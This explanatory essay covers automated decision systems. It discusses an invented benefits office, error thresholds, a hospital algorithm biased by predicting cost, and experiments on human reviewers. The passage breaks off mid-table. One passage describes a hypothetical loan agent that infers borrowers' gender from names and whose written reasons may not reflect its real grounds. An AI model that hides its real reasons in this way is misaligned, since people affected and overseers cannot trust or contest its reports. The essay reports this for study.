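# Human values, bias correction and recourse in automated decision systems

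## What is an automated decision system, and where can people intervene in it?

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or produces the score or recommendation that the decision is mostly based on. Banks use such systems to grant or refuse loans, employers to sort job applications, welfare agencies to check claims, and online platforms to suspend accounts. *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026), a guide by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, adds landlords, courts, insurers and the police to this list of users. The organisation that uses the system to make decisions is the deployer, and the person it makes a decision about is the decision subject. The developer, which built the system, is often a separate company.

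Software that only recommends belongs in the definition because a recommendation can settle a case in practice. From 2017, police in Durham, England, used a tool that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. The EDPS does not call every recommendation tool an automated decision system, but it advises deployers to presume that the machine is deciding where staff rely heavily on its output, and to organise supervision to match.

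The available counts of automated decision systems all include tools that fall outside the definition. In a 2025 OECD survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers, 90% of those in the United States reported that their firms had at least one software tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The average for France, Germany, Italy and Spain was 79%, and the figure for Japan was 40%. These tools include shift schedulers, and not all of them use AI. Tools that sanction poor performance come much closer to making a decision with consequences for someone, and their adoption rate across the six countries was 14%. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that the government's 2025 AI inventory lists 3,611 uses, 1,818 of them in operation or on trial. The total includes chatbots and text summarisers.

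### Rules, scores and language models

The simplest systems apply fixed rules that people write, such as an agency's rules for a benefit, and programmers turn into code. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan grant that this makes decisions consistent, since the software applies each rule the same way every time. But these systems can go wrong even without machine learning, because programmers can mistranslate rules and, where a policy is vague, end up making policy themselves. The software also can't take account of facts it has no field for. In one system for allocating state-provided caregivers, an assessor correctly recorded that an applicant had no foot problems, because the applicant was an amputee. A caseworker would have seen at once that the amputation mattered.

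Statistical systems take their rules from data. Developers fit a model, in effect a long formula, to past cases to find patterns associated with an outcome, such as failure to repay a loan. The model then gives each new case a score. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan distinguish this from machine learning that copies human judgement, such as essay-marking software that reproduces the marks of human graders. The difference matters when someone disputes a result. A lender can check a default score against who actually repaid, at least among the people who got a loan, but the software's marks can only be checked against those of human graders.

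Language models, which developers train on vast amounts of text, can read a whole file and write a recommendation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes a hypothetical loan-servicing agent, meaning a language model that carries out a task in several steps. It reads repayment histories, drafts reminders and proposes restructuring, debt collection or an account freeze. A human reviews about 300 proposals in an eight-hour day, which leaves about a minute and a half for each. The lender holds no record of gender, but the model infers it from the borrower's name when choosing the tone of a letter. An auditor can list the inputs of a fixed-rule system, but a language model's inputs are open-ended, and the reasons it writes down may not be the ones that produced the recommendation.

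### Nine stages in an invented benefits office

There is no standard list of the stages of an automated decision. *Safeguarding Autonomy* (2025), which examines how machine learning affects people's autonomy, uses four, but a longer list is more useful for finding where people can intervene.

Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 claims, of which 1,000 are ineligible. (All the figures for this office are invented.) It wants a statistical system to pick out the ineligible claims, and must first choose what the model will predict. Its records show which past claims its investigators rejected, but this is an imperfect guide to which claims were ineligible, because the investigators made mistakes and never opened most of the files. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) count this mismatch between what an organisation can measure and what it cares about among the recurring shortcomings of systems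 that decide by predicting. Another is that good predictions may not lead to good decisions. For example, a claim may fail today only because it lacks a document that one phone call would bring in. Officials, legislators and claimants' organisations can all argue about the target before the system exists, but an individual claimant usually encounters the system only after the target has been chosen.

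The next stage is the data, which in this case are past claims and employers' wage reports. Claimants have a small part at this stage, since they supply facts and can correct them if the form has a place for corrections. Developers then fit the model to some of the past cases and test it on the rest. They make most of the choices at the model stage, though outside auditors can examine those choices if the office gives them access.

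Once the system is running, the model gives each claim a score. Nobody can do much at that moment beyond fixing a wrong input and running the claim again. The threshold offers more room. It is the score above which the office treats a claim as suspect, and managers choose it. At the threshold they have chosen, the results look like this:

| Invented example | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
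| Ineligible claims | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Eligible claims | 450 | 8,550 | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,250 | 8,750 | 10,000 |

The 450 are false positives, eligible claims that the system flags as ineligible, and they make up 36% of the 1,250 flags. The system wrongly flags only 5% of eligible claims, but eligible claims outnumber ineligible ones by nine to one, so these errors make up a large share of the flags. A lower threshold would catch some of the 200 ineligible claims that the system now misses, but it would also flag more eligible claims by mistake.

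A flag alone doesn't affect anyone. Darapaneni and colleagues insist on separating prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. In the office's system, the score is a prediction and the flag works as a recommendation. A person or a default setting then adopts the flag as the decision, and stopping the payment is the execution. The office could instead respond to a flag by asking for payslips. Caseworkers can intervene between the flag and the action if the office has left room for them to do so.

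The claimant then receives a letter about the decision. For most people this is the first chance to do anything about it, and the letter helps only if it explains how to object. Some people never get this chance, and the EDPS warns that people may not know that an automated system has judged them. If the claimant appeals, an official or a tribunal can reverse the decision.

The last stage is retraining, when the office periodically refits the model to newer cases, using its own past decisions as data. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) describes how a person's details and recorded outcome can join the sample on which developers both retrain and evaluate the model. An eligible claimant who is refused and never appeals may therefore be recorded as ineligible. The next model learns from the mistake, and the tests will not expose it because the test cases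 carry the same false label. A successful appeal prevents this only if someone also corrects the training record.

### In, on and over the loop

A person's role is usually described as in, on or over the loop. A person in the loop acts on each case before the decision takes effect. In the benefits office, a caseworker would have to confirm each of the 1,250 flags before a payment stopped. A person on the loop monitors and intervenes. Payments would stop automatically, and a supervisor would watch the queue and be able to restore them. A person over the loop sets goals and reviews totals, like a manager who decides that the system may flag at most 5% of eligible claims and reads the monthly figures.

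Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a human "in" the loop from a human "on" the loop by their causal role. The process can't produce a decision without a human in the loop, whereas a human on the loop can redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself. Software that needs a person's approval may look almost the same on screen as software that acts unless a person objects in time. But if the software stops benefit payments and the caseworker is off sick, claimants keep their money until someone has looked at the file under the first arrangement and lose it under the second. A supervisor who reviews the logs once a week can change how the system treats future claims, but decisions already in force stand unless the office holds each batch until the review.

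Other authors define these categories differently. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) treats "over the loop" and "on the loop" as synonyms. Baum and Laux class setting limits in advance as a form of being on the loop. The ethics guidelines hosted by the European Commission list "human-in-command" alongside "in the loop" and "on the loop". The Singapore framework also has an "out of the loop" category, for systems with no human involved. It cites the ride-hailing company Grab, which makes over 5,000 trip allocations a minute and judged human review of them infeasible.

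Under the EDPS definition, human oversight requires at least one person to monitor the system, evaluate its decisions and be able to intervene. A caseworker who clicks "approve" 1,250 times without judging anything is in the loop but, as Baum and Laux argue, does not oversee the system. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, many employees processed automated debt notices without proper review. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object to the phrase "human in the loop" for this reason. They argue that it makes decision systems seem safe while hiding what the human does, much as greenwashing makes polluters seem environmentally responsible.

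The objection is much weaker once a deployer states where a person can intervene and what that person can change. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to do this by dividing oversight into a real-time layer, where someone corrects single outputs; a systemic layer, where someone recalibrates or retrains the system; and a compliance layer, where someone enforces legal and contractual duties, if necessary by ordering a retraining. In the benefits office, the caseworker can release a payment but can't change the threshold. That is up to the manager, who never sees the payslips.

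They also see different parts of the system. A caseworker who reviews flags will not see the 200 ineligible claims that the system missed. The manager's monthly totals will show 1,250 flags, but not that 450 of them are wrong. A real office would have no such table. It finds false positives only by investigating, or when claimants complain.

### What a wrongly flagged person can ask

Suppose one of the 450 is a cleaner whose employer paid her three months' back wages in a single month. Her income looked too high for that month, so the system flagged her claim and the office stopped her payments, although she qualifies. She can ask the office six different questions, and each needs its own answer.

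| Concept | Her question |
|---|---|
| Oversight | Was anyone in a position to notice this and stop it? |
| Bias correction | Can the office change the system so that it stops wrongly flagging people like me more often than others? |
| Explanation | Why did the system flag me? |
| Algorithmic recourse | What can I change so that my next claim goes through? |
| Contestation | How do I get this decision reversed? |
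| Redress | Who will make good what I have lost? |

Recourse and contestation are easy to confuse. Recourse means finding something the person can do differently while the system stays as it is. The cleaner, for example, might ask her employer never to pay arrears in one lump sum. Contestation means challenging the decision itself, which she could do by sending in payslips that show the wages belong to three separate months. Recourse alone would serve her poorly, because she would have to rearrange her affairs around the office's mistake. An explanation can help with either. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. She might learn from one that her claim would have passed if that month's income had been €400 lower. She could then work out how to time her wages, or see that the office had misread them.

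Reversing a decision also may not repair all the harm it caused. If she wins her appeal, the payments resume, but the missed weeks, the charge for late rent and the suspicion of fraud on her record may all need separate action. Bias correction addresses how the system treats groups of people. Bias here would mean that the system wrongly flags eligible people with irregular wages more often than eligible people with steady ones, without a justification for the difference. Correcting it might spare hundreds of later claimants from wrongful flags without changing the outcome of her case, and a successful appeal by her would not change the model.

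### Three sources of opacity

Several of her questions depend on finding out how the decision was made. Opacity means that the people affected, or reviewers, cannot find this out. The sociologist Jenna Burrell, in *How the machine thinks* (2016), separated three forms of opacity in systems such as credit scoring and fraud detection. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or state. The second is a lack of technical knowledge among the people who need to understand the system. The third comes from the character of machine learning itself and the scale at which it operates.

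All three could arise in the benefits office, and each would need a different remedy. The office may keep its criteria secret for fear that fraudsters will adapt to them, or because the developer's contract forbids disclosure. A court or a legislature can order it to publish them. Publication alone would not help a cleaner who cannot read code, but an adviser who can read it might be able to help. Complexity is harder to remove. With fixed rules, a programmer who has the code can trace a refusal to the rule behind it. A large statistical model may combine hundreds of inputs that change one another's effects, so even its developers may be unable to give a reason that a person could follow and check. The caseworker who reviews the cleaner's flag faces the same difficulty, because she may see a high score but nothing to show that one month's back pay produced most of it.

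## Which value judgements does a system contain, and why should a person make them?

The managers of the hypothetical benefits office chose its threshold before any caseworker had opened a file. Their choice implies a view of how bad each kind of error is, and we can work out that view with simple algebra.

### The ratio behind a threshold

Let p be the probability that a claim is ineligible, c_FP the harm of flagging an eligible claim, and c_FN the harm of missing an ineligible one. Correct decisions count as no harm. A flag does harm only if the claim is eligible, which has probability 1 − p, so the expected harm of flagging is (1 − p) × c_FP. The expected harm of letting the claim through is p × c_FN. Flagging is no worse than letting it through when

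(1 − p) × c_FP ≤ p × c_FN, which rearranges to p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

If a wrong flag and a missed claim are equally bad, the office should flag at a probability of 0.5 or more. If a wrong flag is four times as bad, the threshold rises to 0.8. Conversely, choosing a threshold of 0.3 implies that a missed claim is about 2.3 times as bad as a wrong flag, even if nobody in the office discussed how the two compare.

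Whether the system is worth having depends on this ratio. The office's threshold produces 450 wrong flags and 200 missed claims. If the office paid all 10,000 claims without checking, it would have no wrong flags and 1,000 missed claims. If the two errors are equally harmful, the system cuts the total harm from 1,000 units to 650. But if a wrong flag is four times as harmful as a missed claim, the total with the system is 2,000 units, twice the harm of paying everyone. At this threshold, the system is worth having only if a wrong flag is less than about 1.8 times as bad as a missed claim.

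The office can't get the ratio from its data. The money it loses on a missed ineligible claim appears in its accounts, but the harm to the cleaner, who may lose her home after a wrong flag, does not. The harm also depends on what follows a flag. If the office only asks for payslips, and asking wrongly is a twentieth as bad as missing an ineligible claim, the right threshold falls to about 0.05. The balance may be different again in medicine. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) gives the example of software that looks for cancer in photographs of skin, where catching more cancers typically means misclassifying more harmless lesions, a trade-off many people would accept.

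### Health cost as a stand-in for health need

The threshold rule depends on p being the probability of the right thing. The best-known case where it wasn't comes from American hospitals. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined commercial software that selected patients for a programme with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored about 200 million people a year in the United States.

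The researchers had the software's scores, inputs and target for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of one large hospital between 2013 and 2015, and the patients' later health records. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The software did not use race as an input. It was meant to find people with complex health needs, but it predicted how much their care would cost in the following year.

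Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, at $5,147 and $4,995 respectively for the median score. But Black patients were sicker. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, a gap of 26.3%. Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of illnesses. The paper attributes this to barriers such as transport and work, and to how the health system treats Black patients and how far they trust it. The paper also simulates replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups are equally ill at the margin. This raises the Black share of patients automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

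They then trained three new models in the same way on different targets. For the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile, the results were:

| What the model predicted | Black patients in the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
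| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The first target captures more of the spending and the third more of the illness. None of the targets is a technical mistake, so choosing between them means deciding what the programme is for.

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new target that combined health with cost. With the inputs and training process unchanged, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They tested this change on the company's dataset, and the researchers hoped to put a better predictor into a later version of the product. The researchers also offered other developers free help in removing bias, according to NIHCM, a health care foundation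 that funded the study. *Guiding principles to address the impact of algorithm bias* has since defined an unbiased health algorithm as one that gives the same score only to patients with the same basic needs. The original software would not have met that definition, although it met the equivalent one for costs.

### Nine jobs for a human

Someone has to choose the target and the harm ratio before the system handles its first case. Ferrari Zumbini (2026) compares several legal systems in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* and describes public bodies as increasingly exercising their discretion in advance, through the design of the software. In the benefits office, caseworkers might once have judged doubtful claims one at a time, but now a manager and a developer have already decided how to treat all of them, perhaps in a contract that no claimant has seen.

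This is a reason for people to make the general choices openly. It is not yet a reason for a person to look at every case. Whether someone should do so depends on what that person is for, and Crootof and colleagues complain that policymakers rarely specify this. They list nine possible roles, shown here with examples from the invented office:

| Role | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors and bias, or adjust to circumstances | A caseworker sees that a high income is back pay |
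| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | A supervisor halts all payment stops after a faulty update |
| Justificatory | Give reasons | An official writes an explanation that the claimant can answer |
| Dignitary | Show respect for the person affected | A claimant tells her story to someone |
| Accountability | Bear responsibility | A named official answers for the stopped payment |
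| Stand-in | Show that something has been done, or represent human values | The office points to its reviewer when critics complain |
| Friction | Slow the process | A required signature delays each payment stop by two days |
| "Warm body" | Preserve a job | The office keeps caseworkers it no longer needs |
| Interface | Connect users to the system | A clerk helps a claimant with the online form |

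One person can fill several of these roles, and some of the roles are meant to make the system slower or less accurate. A reviewer whose job is to slow the system down may do it well without catching any errors.

### Arguments for judging the single case

One argument for human judgement is that a person can respond to circumstances that no rule foresaw. A score for the risk of an operation may assume that surgeons can give a blood transfusion, which is false for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses one. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, calls the principle behind such examples individual justice, which means assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. He argues that only human judgement can serve it in a meaningful way. A statistical model scores a new case by generalising from earlier ones. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi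 (2025), in *Better together?*, add empathy as a reason, with the example of a teacher who asks a failing student what is wrong and learns of a learning disability.

Individual justice can conflict with consistency. A lenient caseworker may make an exception for the cleaner that a stricter colleague would refuse to someone with the same payslips. Caseworkers also generalise from past claimants, even if they don't write the pattern down. The argument for individual justice is stronger for some decisions than for others. Sabera argues in *Beyond "Fairness"* that punishing people on the basis of predictions violates their right to be treated as individuals, however accurate or fair the predictions are. That is plausible for a prison sentence, which is supposed to be based on what the person did, but much less so for a nursing programme that exists to prevent future illness.

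A second argument comes from due process, which in American law requires notice and a chance to be heard before the state takes away someone's liberty or property. *Technological Due Process* (2008), by the legal scholar Danielle Citron, discusses automated decisions in these terms, and Crootof and colleagues cite it on people's tendency to defer too much to machines. A hearing can reveal facts that the system lacks, and a human decider can give reasons that the person can dispute. But a reviewer who can't tell why the score was high can only invent a reason afterwards. It is also no longer obvious that only a person can receive new evidence, since a language model can read a letter and a set of payslips. The cleaner needs someone, or something, with the power to change the outcome once the payslips arrive.

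Corrêa and colleagues base a third argument on accountability. Software has no legal personality, so it cannot pay compensation or be deterred by the threat of having to pay, whereas a human overseer can. This argument is weaker than it seems, because the agency and the developer are already legal persons and a court can hold them liable without any reviewer. A reviewer may even shield them. In 2017 the American destroyer USS John McCain collided with another ship and ten sailors died. Its new navigation system showed which station controlled the steering, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed it was the wrong station. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and then, as Crootof and colleagues recount, committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers. Accountability is a better argument for naming the manager who set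 the threshold than for adding a caseworker who cannot change it.

According to the argument from dignity, a purely automated decision treats a person as an object, a bundle of data. In the strong form of the argument, a human decision-maker shows respect simply by being human. Crootof and colleagues find a weaker form more acceptable, in which the human matters because of what they do, such as listening to context or allowing a challenge. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, doubts the strong form on factual grounds. A claimant who must explain her debts to a hurried official who may dislike her could find a machine less humiliating.

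One version of the argument for human judgment doesn't depend on how anyone feels. A review in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, discusses Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's idea of role-reversible judgment. Under this idea, whoever dispenses justice in a democracy should also be someone the same law could be applied to. Software can't meet that condition, even if it makes fewer mistakes than any judge. The idea fits courts and welfare agencies better than banks, which don't dispense justice when they refuse a loan.

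### The case for repairing the system instead

Huq rejects a general right to a human decision. For tasks that either people or machine learning can perform, he thinks the evidence shows that the machine will often make fewer errors of both kinds. He cites a study of domestic violence cases which estimated that following a model's predictions could cut repeat offending among released defendants from 20% to 10%, though he notes that other researchers dispute whether anyone can predict individual violence. He also notes that in 2018 Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes under pressure from residents, and went back to human decisions, which found far fewer.

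People's reasoning is also hard to inspect, and nobody can quickly retrain all the caseworkers in a country. A written rule or a model can be tested on thousands of cases and repaired once for everyone. If the benefits system has no field for back pay, Huq's answer would be to add one. Reviewing individual cases takes time away from this work, and where the law lists exactly which facts count, a reviewer can't use any others.

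The hospital study partly supports Huq. Changing the target removed most of the measured bias, and no doctor looking at one patient could have seen that the target was wrong. But the researchers could find the fault only because they had access that developers of commercial systems seldom give to outsiders. The study also shows a gap in Huq's alternative, a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". Calibration means that the scores match what later happens. The hospital software was well calibrated for cost, so a right to calibration is of little use until someone decides what the scores should predict.

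Huq is least convincing about the person who is wrongly refused today. He discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whom an automated background check wrongly flagged, and who was refused federal housing assistance until one conscientious official looked into it. Huq asks whether the system was flawed, not whether it erred in her case, since some wrongful convictions are tolerated even in criminal trials. But people convicted in those trials can appeal, and improving the model a year later would not have helped Taylor get housing when she was refused. An office that reviews individual cases could also use the errors it finds to repair the system, and Huq accepts this use of individual review.

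### Do people find a decision fairer with a human involved?

In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, a review article in a psychology magazine, reports a growing number of studies in which affected people and the wider public feel more comfortable with AI in high-stakes decisions when a human takes part. People expect a human to consider their circumstances, explain the result and be open to persuasion, and they expect to have someone to hold responsible. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman in which a decision seemed less legitimate the more AI was involved, but it mattered far more whether the data had been gathered for the decision or put together by a third party. An agency that adds a human reviewer but keeps buying data from brokers may therefore leave the larger of these two objections unaddressed.

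Human oversight can also reassure people without protecting them better. In-Mind finds much less evidence that overseers reduce the risks of AI than that they make people more willing to accept it, and warns that even a human whose role is purely symbolic can create trust. Patients may assume that a doctor who approves a machine's diagnosis could explain or overrule it, when the doctor can do neither.

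At the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors had a say in who joined the programme. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have made the group 18.3% Black, and picking those with the worst predicted health among them would have made it 26.9% Black. The doctors' involvement therefore gave Black patients little reason to feel reassured.

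## Do human reviewers catch a system's errors and biases?

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's research service, recruited them in the summer of 2023. Each participant chose one applicant from each of twelve pairs to hire or lend to. Some of them got advice from a system that discriminates.

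The applicants were real people, though the jobs and loans existed only in the experiment. Earlier that year, 528 members of the public had added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they received money and decided how much to pay back. Recruiters earned more if the person they picked had done well at the sums, and bankers earned more if the person had repaid a lot. About a third of the professionals decided alone. The rest saw grades from one of two models that the researchers had trained on the applicants' results. The "generic" model used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans, while the "fair" model left out both characteristics. The researchers told the professionals which model they had, and warned users of the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The generic model's screen also showed a grade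 for gender beside each applicant.

The professionals followed the two models equally often, but neither very often. Even when a model graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose the higher-graded one only about 55% of the time. Bankers who decided alone got back 109 units for every 100 they lent, about what they would have got by choosing at random. With the generic model, bankers got 110, and with the fair one 107. Following the generic model every time would have returned 120, but this figure is probably too high because the researchers calculated it on the same applicants they had used to train the model.

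Even this weak influence changed whom the professionals chose. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans. The preference for women disappeared with the fair model, and they chose fewer Italians with the generic model. The team's accounts of the generic model's effect on women differ. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, describes a new bias against women, while the results chapter of the full report describes a weaker bias against men overall and a bias against women among male professionals.

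German professionals still favoured Germans when they used the fair model, since they could see each applicant's nationality. The preferences that professionals had stated before they started also affected their choices about as much with either model as without one.

In later interviews, thirteen of the professionals said they saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even where these conflicted with their own idea of fairness. They thought they could judge "soft" qualities better than AI could, and asked for feedback on how their decisions turned out and guidance on when to override the AI. Their accounts may not accurately describe what they did. In the experiment, people who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it, and users of the generic model and users of the fair model gave their models similar ratings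 for fairness.

### Choosing between equally good candidates

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The JRC team saw little of it and concluded that the professionals in its study were more prone to algorithm aversion, an unwillingness to take a machine's advice. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), an American experiment, found nearly the opposite. It analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 people recruited online. For each decision, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the researchers had checked that all four were similarly qualified. The fifth was unqualified, to catch inattentive participants. An attentive participant therefore had to choose two people from one group and one from the other.

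The recommendations came from a simulated AI. To set a realistic "moderate" level of bias, the researchers had three real language models rank CVs and measured how often White candidates came out on top. They also reversed this bias, and added a severe version in which the AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The results for high-status jobs, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner, were:

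| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured White candidates | Estimated chance that participants chose mostly White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants noticeably departed from the AI's recommendations only when its bias was severe, and even then not by much. Those who called the recommendations low in quality were only partly protected from the bias. Among them, severe bias against White candidates still cut the chance of choosing mostly White candidates for a high-status job by about 45 percentage points.

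These participants had less reason to resist than the JRC's professionals did. They were short of time, and their pay did not depend on whom they chose. The four candidates were about equally good, so participants could accept the AI's choice without choosing worse candidates, and the experiment doesn't show whether they would have passed over a clearly better one. The bias was also hard to see. Each participant saw only one severely biased list, and a tool that picked two of the four candidates at random would pick two from the same group a third of the time. A reviewer would have to keep a tally over many lists to notice the pattern. The benefits caseworker has the same problem, because she can't tell from any single file that the system wrongly flags people with irregular wages more often than others.

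Telling reviewers about a bias may help if they get the information in a usable form. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), participants judged parole cases alone, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus an explanation of its fairness. The researchers controlled the bias in the historical records so that they could separate it from the participants' own bias. The explanations made decisions fairer. By contrast, the JRC's warnings did not make its professionals less willing to follow the generic model.

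### Earlier experiments with bail scores and school tests

Research on American bail decisions had already found that people use advice unevenly. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 554 online participants to estimate the chance that a defendant, if released before trial, would fail to appear in court or be arrested again. Each participant judged 25 real defendants from a set of 500, with or without a score from a statistical model. All the defendants had been released, so the researchers knew the actual outcomes.

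Seeing the score reduced false positives, which here means giving a risk of at least 50% to someone who went on to do neither of these things. The false positive rate was 17.7% for participants who worked alone and 14.8% for those who saw the score, and the improvement was proportionally similar for Black and White defendants. The score alone would have had a rate of 10.1%, so participants increased the error rate by departing from it. More confident participants also tended to do worse, which means that participants were poor judges of when to trust themselves.

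To find out how far the score moved people, Green and Chen defined its influence on the estimates for a defendant as

influence = (t − c) / (r − c),

where c is the average estimate of people without the score, t is the average estimate of people with it, and r is the score itself. If people alone put the risk at 40%, the score says 60% and people who see it say 50%, the influence is 0.5. When the score was lower than people's own estimate, its influence was about 0.6 for both races. When it was higher, the influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for White ones. Participants also went above the score in 30% of their predictions about Black defendants, compared with 22% for White defendants. Race itself did not explain these upward departures once the researchers accounted for other facts. Participants were reacting to things like earlier convictions, which were more common among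 the Black defendants and which the model had already counted.

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about the person concerned. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 participants followed an algorithm no more closely than they followed a human expert who gave equivalent advice, so there was no sign of automation bias. In the second, 904 participants followed advice more when it matched a group stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The third, with 1,345 civil servants, found no selective adherence. It ran shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made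 civil servants more alert to discrimination. This explanation is plausible, but they could not test it because they had no comparable group from before the scandal.

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, looked at whether reviewers correct the errors that matter most. They asked 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict how American pupils ranked in a maths test, on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants chose whether to get their predictions from a statistical model or another person. One group had to accept the prediction, while the other could change it.

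Participants who could change the system's predictions did so 63% of the time, so they were not simply approving whatever they saw. But their final predictions were slightly less accurate, off by 18.0 points on average, compared with 17.4 for participants who had to accept the system's predictions. More worryingly, they changed 60% of the worst quarter of predictions, which were off by at least 26 points, compared with 64% of the rest, and their changes to the worst predictions were smaller.

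Participants who missed the model's errors weren't necessarily careless. They saw the same nine facts about each pupil that the model used. A prediction is badly wrong when those facts are misleading, for example when a pupil who looks weak on paper does very well, and the same facts would mislead a reviewer too.

### What people and machines achieve together

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, which is a small effect. They did better than people working without AI, by 0.64 standard deviations. Both results can be true because the AI alone often did better than people alone. It improved people's decisions, but they lost some of the improvement by overruling it when it was right.

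Where people were better than the AI to begin with, combining the two tended to give better results than either alone, but where the AI was better, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone. The combination also did worse at making decisions than at creating content, such as text. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI has improved a great deal since then. If better systems follow the same pattern, reviewers who can overrule them will lower accuracy in more tasks, at least where only accuracy matters.

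A more recent experiment, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), departs from this pattern. It had people check whether a creditor's papers met the legal requirements for winning a ruling against a debtor who hadn't responded to a lawsuit. On the requirement covering the date of the last payment and whether the debt was too old to sue over, people working alone were right 78% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and people with the AI 88%. The AI alone did better than unassisted people on all seven requirements, and people with the AI did better still on six of them, by one to three percentage points. On the seventh, whether the creditor's request matched the original complaint, the AI's help made almost no difference. But when the AI was wrong, assisted reviewers tended to do slightly worse than people who hadn't seen its answer. A court that had relied on unassisted staff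 would gain from this tool, even though its staff would miss some errors they used to catch.

### Reviewers at work

Some reviewers do much better in real jobs. The strongest example is from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners see a risk score for each report of child abuse or neglect and decide whether it needs investigating. For a time, a technical fault produced wrong scores without anyone noticing. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the scores the screeners saw with the correct ones, which were calculated later. It reports that screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had other information about the family and the allegation, and the wrong score did not fit it.

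This is good evidence that experienced staff can catch faulty outputs. It is weaker evidence on whether they can catch bias, or a model that works as designed but predicts the wrong thing. In this study, an error is a score that differs from the one a properly working tool would have shown, and that score may also have been a poor guide to the danger to the child.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found that 90% of bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode its recommendations, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to react less strongly to striking events. Judges as a group reduced accuracy, but banning overrides would also have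 prevented the best judges from improving on the algorithm's decisions.

Recruiters in Denmark made a biased system's results more equal. Jobindex, the country's largest job portal, uses a model to recommend 100 candidates for each vacancy. Its recruiters can contact people from this list, search for others themselves, or do both. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. They divided a woman's chance of selection by a man's, so that 1 means equal chances:

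| Candidates | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| Recruiter looked at the list: the model's top choices | 0.71 |
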